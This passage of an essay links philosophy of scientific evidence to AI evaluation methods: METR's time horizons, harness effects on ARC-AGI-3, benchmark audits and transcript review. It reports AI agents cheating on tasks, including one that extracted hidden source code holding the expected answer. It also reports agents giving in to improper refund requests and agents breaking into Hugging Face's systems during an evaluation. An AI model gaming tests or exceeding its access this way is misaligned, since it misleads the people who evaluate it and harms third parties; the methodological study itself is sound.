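- *Po-hsing*, or "bushy stars", were usually comets without a visible tail. Some of them did not move, so they could have been novae, which are stars that suddenly brighten. But where the observers noted how long these objects stayed visible, the time is too short for a supernova, the much larger explosion of a star.
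- *K'o-hsing*, or "guest stars", include the famous new stars of 1006, 1054, 1572 and 1604, which were all supernovae. They also include more than 20 objects that moved across the sky and so may well have been comets.

Modern astrophysics has no concept of a guest star, so the statement that a guest star appeared in 1054 can't test a modern theory directly. Astronomers have to use the details the observers wrote down instead, such as whether the object moved, whether it had a tail and when it faded. F. Richard Stephenson and David Green used a Chinese record to work out that the guest star that appeared on 4 July 1054 was last visible on 6 April 1056, about 21 months later. Quantitative models of how supernovae and their remnants develop need exact dates for each stage, and this date can help constrain them.

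The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. Babylonian astrologers recorded eclipses on clay tablets to help them make predictions, and geophysicists now use the tablets to study why the Earth's day is getting longer. Astronomers can calculate when an ancient eclipse happened from the motions of the Sun and Moon, and the recorded place and time of day show how far the Earth had turned by then. The Babylonians' astrology doesn't affect the calculation, because geophysicists can separate it from the observation.

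How far back scientists can retrace a result depends on what has survived. They can undo some steps by calculation. If a laboratory publishes the age of a rock along with the formula and decay rates it used, another laboratory can work back to the ratio of argon to potassium and apply better decay rates. They can't undo averaging, since nobody can recover 25 readings from their mean. Reprocessing also can't supply what the first observer never noted. If the only surviving entry for some year is that a guest star appeared, astronomers can't find out whether it moved.

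Boyd accepts that scientists lose some evidence in this way when they move to a new theory. She thinks they would lose much more if evidence consisted only of finished results. Scientists could then set aside most of their predecessors' findings whenever their concepts changed, and it would be suspiciously easy for a new theory to fit what was left.

Reprocessing also lets scientists test rival theories with the same data. Stars in the outer parts of many galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Some physicists propose that galaxies contain unseen particles, and others propose a different law of gravity. Each camp can process the same measurements of orbital speed differently to constrain its own theory. Boyd says this helps resolve "local underdetermination", the common situation in which several theories fit the evidence so far.

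Bakshi replies that this is not the problem of underdetermination. *Counting the Deer in Princeton* explains that in Quine's version of the problem, two theories account equally well for all possible evidence, so combining datasets could never decide between them. That is correct, but Boyd claims to deal only with temporary underdetermination.

### Combining results

Metadata also matter when scientists pool results. Boyd's example is the Dark Energy Survey, whose researchers study why the expansion of the universe is accelerating. They combine six kinds of measurement, including the clustering of galaxies, the brightness of distant supernovae, and how gravity bends light from distant galaxies. Several of these reflect the same distribution of matter and share systematic errors. If the researchers analysed each measurement separately and then merged the results as though they were independent,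 they could easily get the wrong answer.

A simple case shows why. Suppose two estimates of a quantity each have a standard error of $\sigma$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and averaging the two estimates reduces the standard error by about 29%. If $\rho$ is 0.8, averaging reduces it by only about 5%. Someone who assumes independence in the second case will report much more precision than the data support. The two estimates look the same in both cases, so detecting the shared error requires knowing how each was made.

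Bakshi asks what is new here, since nobody thinks scientists can combine results carelessly. The advice isn't new to cosmologists, and the Dark Energy Survey's researchers were already following it. Boyd's contribution is mostly to explain why it is sound.

### When a null result counts

Boyd's most useful example is an experiment that physicists nearly got wrong, one of those that found weak neutral currents, the particle interactions that Bogen and Woodward also discuss. A neutrino that hits a target can cause either a charged-current event, in which a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) comes out, or a neutral-current event, in which a neutrino comes out instead of a muon.

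When the physicists first planned the experiment, most of their colleagues assumed that neutral currents did not exist. The plan included a muon trigger, an electronic device that would make the detector record only events that contained a muon. The trigger would have discarded every neutral-current event. The physicists noticed in time and changed the design, and the experiment later detected neutral currents.

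Boyd points out that if the experimenters had kept the muon trigger, the detector would have recorded no neutral-current events whether or not neutral currents existed. Taken together with the fact that the detector had a muon trigger, this result would have been consistent both with theories that include neutral currents and with theories that don't. It would have been tempting, though, to conclude from the absence of events alone that neutral currents didn't exist.

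The likelihood ratio makes this precise. Suppose that, if neutral currents exist, about $N$ such events should occur during the experiment, and that the detector records a fraction $f$ of them. The chance that it records none is then about $e^{-fN}$. If neutral currents don't exist, it will certainly record none, leaving aside other events that look similar. So the likelihood ratio in favour of their not existing is

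$$\frac{1}{e^{-fN}} = e^{fN}$$

If neutral currents would produce 30 events and the detector records a tenth of them, recording none gives a likelihood ratio of about 20, which is fairly strong evidence against neutral currents. With the muon trigger, the detector can't record any of these events ($f = 0$), so the ratio is 1 however long the experiment runs.

A null result, in which a test finds no effect, is therefore evidence that the effect is absent only to the extent that the test could have detected it. The same is true of the pharmacy chain's perfect score, which is also a null result.

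### Can data do without their history?

Leonelli has argued that databases "free" data from the setting in which scientists produced them. Information about provenance accompanies the data, but people can look at the data without it. In Leonelli's view, this lets a biologist browse a database for data that might be relevant to a new project. But to judge whether the data are reliable, the biologist needs to know how they were produced.

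Boyd compares the browsing to window shopping and does not object to it, but she does object to calling the data liberated, because a user who ignores the metadata for a while must still return to them before using the data as evidence. The data are therefore never permanently free of their history. Leonelli also says that users need the metadata at that point, so the two disagree mostly about wording.

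Boyd and Leonelli differ substantively on one point, and Boyd seems to have the better case. Leonelli's account suggests that people can judge whether data are relevant without knowing their provenance, and need it only to judge reliability. But data from a detector with a muon trigger would have been irrelevant to the existence of neutral currents, however reliable, and nobody could have discovered this from the data alone. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent Evidential Discordance*, take the similarly strict view that a spreadsheet of measurements could not support any scientific claim if it came with no information about the instruments, time or place.

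### Where the record ends

If evidence had to include everything that went into a result, nobody would ever have had any evidence, because the history of a result has no obvious end. A laboratory's records might show that its thermometer had been checked against a better one, but then they would also have to show that the better one was accurate.

Boyd answers with the philosopher Peter Railton's idea of an ideal explanatory text, which would contain everything that helps to explain an event. A good explanation gives only the part that somebody needs. If a child asks why one lobster is blue, it is enough to say that it has a rare random mutation, without explaining the theory of evolution. Boyd similarly thinks of an enriched line of evidence as a possibly endless store of information that scientists consult when they have reason to. They can usually trust an instrument without reading its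 whole calibration history, but sometimes they can't take its reliability for granted.

This deals with how much of the record people have to read, but not how much they have to write down. Railton's ideal text doesn't depend on anybody having written it, whereas scientists can consult metadata only if someone has kept them. Whoever decides what to keep can't know which details will matter. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros note that real metadata are often scattered and full of gaps.

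They also describe a case in which the time zone of a clock turned out to be important evidence, though few people would think of it as such. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space predicted by general relativity. He was looking for vibrations smaller than an atomic nucleus in a large aluminium bar, and to rule out local disturbances he looked for spikes that occurred in two separate bars at the same moment. When he compared his recordings with those from another university, he found a strong match. It later emerged that the two laboratories had used different time zone settings. The spikes Weber took to be simultaneous were four hours apart, so they couldn't have come from the same wave. Nobody could have explained the match without knowing the time zone settings.

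### Does this remove conflict too easily?

Almost any two results become compatible if each has enough conditions attached. If one team finds that a drug works and another finds that it doesn't, each can be right about its own conditions. But an account of evidence in which results never conflict couldn't help us choose between theories.

Boyd's account does not go that far. Let $x$ and $y$ be two sets of assumptions and $p$ a claim. The statements "if $x$, then $p$" and "if $y$, then not $p$" are consistent, but together they imply that $x$ and $y$ can't both be true. The conflict between Hubble's figure of 500 and Planck's 67.8 therefore remains, as a conflict between the assumptions behind them. It is easier to investigate in that form, because astronomers could do little with the difference between the numbers alone but could check the luminosity of Cepheids.

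Bakshi raises a related difficulty. Suppose a cosmological hypothesis predicts a particular value for the Hubble parameter. The statement "if these assumptions hold, the value is 67.8" can't confirm or refute the prediction until somebody asserts that the assumptions hold, and Boyd gives no rule for when a person may assert that. Boyd would have to reply that she set out to explain only what it takes for a theory to be consistent with the evidence. That reply is enough to defend her paper against Bakshi's objection, but scientists also need to know which results to believe.

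Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros build on Boyd's account to address this. They distinguish three reasons why studies disagree: isolated mistakes, such as a mistyped number; random noise; and bias, a systematic error in how at least one team collects or processes its data. As with the melting point of lead, more data will reduce the noise but not the bias.

Their method is to compare the two lines of evidence step by step to find where they differ. Other laboratories that tried to repeat Weber's work mostly found nothing, but their set-ups differed from his in at least four ways. They used different sensors, different electronics and, in some cases, different materials for the bar. They also used both the strength of the signal and its phase (the timing of the vibration) to pick out spikes, while Weber used only the strength. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

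Finding a difference doesn't show which team is right. For that, Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros compare what each step actually did with what it was supposed to do. They write the intended effect of step $i$ as a function $f_i$, which turns the records at one stage into the records at the next, so that a whole line of evidence with $n$ steps should amount to

$$F = f_n \circ \dots \circ f_2 \circ f_1$$

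If a team chose a sensor because its error was supposed to be below some limit, and the real error is ten times that limit, that step has failed. Every later step is then in doubt, because each takes its input from the one before. The metadata are essential because they specify what each step was meant to do.

This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it can't settle every dispute. Nobody knew how strong a gravitational wave would be or whether Weber's bar could detect one, so nobody could say exactly what his apparatus should have recorded. Most physicists had stopped believing his results by 1975, although his critics also found fault with most of the experiments that contradicted him. Physicists did not confirm that gravitational waves exist until 2015, when they used a very different kind of detector.

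A dispute in psychology shows how scientists can both misuse experimental conditions and put them to good use. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age, such as "bingo" and "Florida". When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to reproduce this in 2012, Bargh suggested that small but crucial differences in procedure might be responsible. This kind of defence can protect a finding from any failed replication, because no two experiments are identical.

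Bargh's team had timed people with a stopwatch. Doyen's team used infrared sensors, doubled the number of participants, and recruited experimenters who didn't know the purpose of the study. Doyen's team suggested its own condition, that the effect appeared only when the experimenters knew which participants had seen the words about old age. Other psychologists can check this by changing what the experimenters know and keeping everything else the same, which they can't do with an appeal to unnamed differences.

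## How an evaluation score is produced

An AI evaluation has a line of evidence, in Boyd's sense, that runs from transcripts to a published score. A transcript records what an AI model read, wrote and did during one attempt at a task. Evaluators make many choices in turning thousands of transcripts into one score, and several of these choices can change the score by a factor of two or more.

METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do without human help, has described its choices in unusual detail. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that an AI model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean the model can work alone for two hours.

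METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the steps of an evaluation. METR gets access to the AI model, tries it on a small set of practice tasks, and then runs it several times on each task in a larger set. Staff check the transcripts for cheating, change some scores and fit a curve. The process usually takes at least a week or two, partly because software breaks and some tasks need repairs.

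### Choosing the AI model and the tasks

Evaluators first have to decide which version of an AI model to test, and with which safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final version and one called "railfree", a name that suggests fewer safeguards. The choice can affect the score because safeguards can make a model refuse a task, and a refusal counts as a failure.

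METR's current set contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the hardest take more than 20 hours. The tasks come from three separate collections, so pooling them is a small example of what Bokulich calls data fusion.

In another January post, METR (2026) explained how it built this set. It had added 73 tasks to an earlier set of 170, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. It had also switched to different software for running the tests. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR thinks most of the change came from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs. The estimated doubling time for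 horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days on the old tasks to 131 days on the new ones.

METR also has to assign every task a length. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the task, then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reported that only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed more time than those who succeeded, leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are.

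The choice of whom to time probably matters more. Kwa and colleagues also timed work on METR's own code and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR bases its task lengths on people new to a project, so its time horizons would be much shorter if it had timed experts on their own code.

METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks, those rated at eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. This resembles what Bokulich calls interpolation, since a judgement replaces a missing measurement.

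### The harness

METR uses the practice tasks to choose a suitable harness and to fix failures unrelated to ability. The choice of harness can have little effect. When METR ran its old tasks in both the old and new software, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in one and 78 minutes in the other, and for most AI models chance could explain the difference.

The effect was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions an AI model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the same model two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

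ARC Prize got the lower score with its Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's AI models. With this harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by OpenAI to keep Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the history when it gets long.

The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much an AI model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's full results make it possible to separate the two influences:

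| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the gap between the harnesses is about 36 points, so the harness explains nearly all of the difference between the headline scores. Effort has a large effect in the Standard harness and almost none in the other, probably because an AI model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the same game repeatedly.

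OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games in the official harness. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI recommends these settings to evaluators because it uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product.

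ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up makes comparisons fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It also wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a harness for a particular task. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good reason to exclude harnesses built for particular games, but it hardly applies to OpenAI's memory features, which are general-purpose.

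ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them separately. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, while the Provider Adapter score is more relevant for predicting how well Astra would play inside an OpenAI product.

### Budgets and repeated attempts

Evaluators also decide when an AI model must stop. METR limits time and tokens, the small units of text that an AI model reads and writes, and later checks whether the model had enough of both. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each tenfold increase in tokens improved AI agents' performance on cybersecurity tasks by roughly the same amount. (An AI agent is an AI model in a harness that lets it take actions, such as running code.) A low token limit could therefore make a dangerous agent look fairly harmless.

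Budgets can also be financial. ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but the Astra runs that ARC Prize reports each cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. Astra might have scored lower if ARC Prize had stopped each run at the limit.

The score depends on how many attempts the agent makes at each task and on whether evaluators count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds or only if all of them do. Suppose an agent completes a task 70% of the time. In five independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is $1 - 0.3^5$, or about 99.8%, and its chance of succeeding every time is $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

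More attempts also reduce the influence of luck. METR runs each task about six to eight times. ARC Prize uses a single run, which makes some of Astra's results hard to interpret. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. The difference may have a real cause, but one run at each setting can't rule out chance.

### Grading

Grading converts a piece of work into a pass or a fail. Some of METR's tasks are scored on a continuous scale, and METR counts a score as a pass if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. An agent that just misses the threshold gets the same result as one that did nothing.

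Automatic grading can be badly wrong even after experts have checked it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. An AI model receives the code and a description of a bug and has to write a fix, which a program then checks by running tests the model can't see. OpenAI put the set together in 2024, after expert software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and removed the faulty ones they found.

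OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of the 138 problems that the company's AI model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs, but its description covered only one.

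The faulty problems make up about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If no AI model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only about 3 percentage points above the best reported score of 80.9%.

But AI models passed some of these problems, apparently because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared in a later release of the software. OpenAI also got AI models from three companies, itself included, to reproduce fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Faulty tests lower the score and memorised answers raise it, and nobody can tell from the score alone how large either effect is.

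The audit could also have missed many tests that were too lenient and accepted bad fixes. OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict. The lenient tests would mostly be among the 362 problems that nobody audited.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 to be broken. The best AI model nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. This time OpenAI did find tests that let incomplete fixes through, and the engineers considered this the main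 fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

OpenAI benefits when people blame low scores on the test, but it had built one of the two benchmarks it criticised here and recommended the other. It also published examples from the one it built that other people can check.

### What the transcripts contain

A pass or fail score doesn't show how the AI model reached that result. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of transcripts, which they call logs, and collected similar findings from other evaluators. They describe three kinds of problem that evaluators can miss by looking only at final scores.

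- Scores can misstate what an agent is capable of. Some agents found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs, and others copied a fix from a later version of the code. On the other hand, a scoring bug in one of METR's task collections led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.
- Scores can be a poor guide to how useful an agent will be. For instance, an agent that is good at navigating websites may still get stuck on pop-ups.
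- An agent can do something harmful that the score doesn't reflect. An agent that fails because of a typing error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting part of a project.

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles airline customer service. Another AI model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a policy document and make changes in a database. They examined results for 13 AI models, using the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts.

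They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was faulty. When they excluded these tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These two averages imply that the agents had scored only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. Kirgis and colleagues started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, so removing tasks from that group was bound to raise the score. The exclusions still seem justified, because the researchers checked each task by hand and another team had already found many of the same errors. But like OpenAI's first audit, this search wasn't designed to find tasks that were too easy to pass.

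Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 valid tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline would care a lot about this difference. The researchers predict that such agents would do much worse with real customers who push back. This is plausible, but their evidence comes only from simulated customers and a small number of tasks.

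Nobody can read millions of words of transcripts, so evaluators have to use AI models to read them, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task. They also recommend that people check a sample of the AI model's labels to measure its error rate, which most evaluators don't know for their own graders.

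The record of what AI agents did during an evaluation is sometimes far more important than their score. This was the case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### From pass rates to a time horizon

Once METR has graded the attempts, it has a pass rate and a human time for each task. It combines the two by fitting a curve, on the assumption that an AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

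$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the AI model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is nearly the formula from item response theory, with $\log_2 h$ as the ability and $\log_2 t$ as the difficulty. Psychometricians normally estimate a question's difficulty from how test-takers answer it, whereas METR uses human time.

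Take an invented AI model with $h = 60$ minutes and $\beta = 0.6$. On a 60-minute task the exponent is 0, so the chance of success is 50%. A 120-minute task is one doubling longer, which gives

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.6}} \approx 35\%$$

The 80% horizon is the length of task at which the chance of success is 80%. For that, $\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$ has to equal $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than an hour:

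$$t = \frac{60}{2^{2.31}} \approx 12 \text{ minutes}$$

An AI model with a one-hour horizon may therefore be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 12 minutes. Real AI models are similar. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. (METR uses natural logarithms in its own formulas, which changes the value of $\beta$ but not the curve.)

The fitted curve is a data model. No transcript contains a value for $h$, just as the notebook in Suppes's learning experiment had no column for $\theta$. The curve is another case of data fusion, because it combines records of people with records of an AI model.

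A smooth curve can hide differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the older task set. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance of success on every task near its horizon.

To fit the curve, METR's program searches for the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives each task in a family of $n$ similar tasks a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

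Until March 2026 the program also mistakenly subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$, which favoured flatter curves. A strong AI model passes most of METR's tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones. A curve that is too flat falls to 50% at an even longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. In a post that month on its modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that removing the penalty had cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, with no change to the transcripts or grades.

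Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks. In another check, METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

METR also tried other kinds of curve. For recent AI models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR then tested how well each curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. The most accurate method used the same slope for every AI model, but METR's standard method, which estimates a separate slope for each, was nearly as accurate.

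### What the error bars cover

METR calculates its error bars by resampling its data. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It fits a new curve to each sample, and the error bars span the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 320 minutes in January, with error bars from 170 to 729 minutes.

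Most of this width comes from which tasks METR happened to include, and a few tasks can have a large effect. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to about 7. Most of the fall came from a few long machine learning tasks on which the model had done especially well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

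Kwa and colleagues test every AI model on the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise every model's horizon. They are therefore more confident about the trend than about any single model's horizon.

The range does not account for errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of its guesses at task lengths are within a factor of four of the truth. The longest estimates are long partly because somebody guessed too high, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest AI models. Correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. The error is systematic, so repeating the measurement wouldn't reduce it.

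METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has little evidence about the task length at which a very strong AI model's success rate would fall to 50%. It now warns that estimates of this length, called the model's time horizon, are unreliable above 16 hours.

### How to score cheating

Before METR fits the curve, it has to decide what to do with attempts in which the AI model cheated. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

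METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways:

- Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, though the transcripts are the same. Much of this gap arises because METR has few long tasks, and those largely determine where a strong AI model's curve reaches 50%. When METR left out the cheating attempts, several of the most informative long tasks had no data.

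Rescoring is a correction in Bokulich's sense, but a less secure one than in a gravity survey, because METR doesn't know whether Sol could have solved the tasks it cheated on without cheating. Counting those attempts as failures understates Sol's ability if it could have, and counting them as successes overstates its ability if it couldn't. Leaving them out avoids bias only if Sol would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, but it may have cheated mainly on tasks it found hard. The most direct fix would be to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

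METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading AI models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

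## What a score says about a capability

METR's transcripts record only GPT-5.6 Sol's performance, so they can't by themselves establish whether it was capable of doing certain tasks without cheating. Inferring a capability from a score requires a further argument, which depends on what a capability is.

### Would it succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the old idea that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. In their version for AI, a model can do X if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method for choosing each next word, and any software around the model.

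Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A single correct verdict could be luck, and a mistake in a badly lit room wouldn't count for much against him. But even a perfect record might not show that he has the ability. He may have already seen all the vases with their labels, or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. This is why Harding and Sharadin think reliable success isn't enough, and add the requirement about trying.

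It isn't obvious what trying means for a language model. Harding and Sharadin say that an AI model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. To check this, they suggest a test with two parts:

- If evaluators change something that matters to X, the output should change.
- If they change something that doesn't matter to X, the output should stay the same.

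Suppose a user asks an AI model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when the user changes 23 to 24, and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". But if the user had first told it to answer 57 to everything, it would answer 57 to both 23 + 34 and 24 + 34. Its correct answer to the first question would then be a coincidence and no evidence that it can add.

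To evaluate a capability, Harding and Sharadin would run many questions under several sets of background conditions and discard every output where the AI model wasn't trying. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions. They warn against drawing conclusions when the model tried on only a narrow range of questions.

They would also let the conditions differ between AI models, because a prompt that helps one may hinder another. On this view, ARC Prize's Standard harness compares how well AI models perform in identical conditions, which isn't quite the same as comparing what they can do.

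Harding and Sharadin discuss a difficult case for their analysis, in which safety training works so well that no prompt could ever get an AI model to try to write hate speech. We might say the model had lost the ability, yet it could still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One possible fix is to require that some course of action actually open to the model would lead to success. The case was hypothetical when they wrote, because suitable prompts could get around safety training and a little further training could undo it.

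### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

Harding and Sharadin's definition gives a yes or no answer once someone has decided how much reliability is enough. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, want a graded measurement instead. They argue that capabilities and propensities are dispositions, stable properties that concern what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. An engineer would measure its fragility by finding out how the chance of breaking depends on the force of the blow.

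Voudouris and colleagues write a disposition as

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

where $v$ is a behaviour, such as giving the right answer, $\pi$ stands for the features of the situation that affect it, and $\theta$ stands for the relevant properties of the AI system. Evaluators measure the disposition by keeping the system fixed, varying $\pi$, and recording how the probability of $v$ changes. It is a capability if $\pi$ consists of task demands, such as the length of a calculation. It is a propensity if $\pi$ consists of incentives, such as signs that somebody is watching.

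Their example of a capability is arithmetic. The evaluators first propose features that might make a problem hard, such as the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. They can measure all of these before any AI model attempts the problem. They then vary each feature and see how the success rate changes. They might find, for example, that an AI model handles long numbers well but that its success rate drops sharply after six steps.

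Voudouris and colleagues use honesty under pressure as their example of a propensity. The evaluators vary how far the user justifies a request on moral grounds, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. These features don't make it harder for the system to produce an answer, but they may affect which answer it gives. However, Voudouris and colleagues propose to record whether the system gives forbidden advice. That seems to measure willingness to break rules more than honesty, since a system can be truthful whether it declines a request or complies with it.

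Neither illustration comes with data, and the hard part is finding the right features. METR's time horizon partly follows this approach, with the time a task takes people as the task demand. But GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others, so something besides that time must have made tasks hard for it.

Voudouris and colleagues hope that their approach will also work for tasks too dangerous to test, such as designing a virus. Evaluators would vary the same demands in harmless tasks and extrapolate to the dangerous ones, much as engineers estimate the strength of a structure without destroying it. Voudouris and colleagues admit that demands shared by harmless and dangerous tasks are difficult to find. Extrapolation would also miss sudden changes. An evaluator who only tested arithmetic problems of up to five steps would have no warning if performance collapsed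 after six.

### Averages, red-teaming and item response theory

Evaluators usually report an average benchmark score for capabilities and often rely on red-teaming for propensities. Voudouris and colleagues think neither counts as measurement.

One of the complaints Voudouris and colleagues make is that nobody knows what an average score represents. Suppose an AI model gets 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems. It may fail on long calculations or on abstract ideas, and the score doesn't distinguish these. They compare this to measuring the temperature of tea with eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate that may melt and a hand that may flinch. If five of the eight respond, the tea has "a temperature of 62.5%". Hotter tea would get a higher score, but the same tea might also get a higher score with different indicators.

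Critics also object that it is often unclear whether a score reflects the AI model, its filters, its tools or the people using it. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers test whether AI helps people do something dangerous, and the result depends heavily on how skilled and motivated those people are. Finally, people can write and mark benchmark questions only up to the limit of their own knowledge, and they can't ethically test some dangerous abilities at all.

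Another drawback of red-teaming is that testers look only where they expect trouble. If they get a harmful reply on the 500th attempt, they have learned little about how the risk varies with the user's behaviour. This is a fair criticism of red-teaming as a measurement, but people often do it for another reason, such as finding out whether a filter can be beaten, which takes only one successful attempt.

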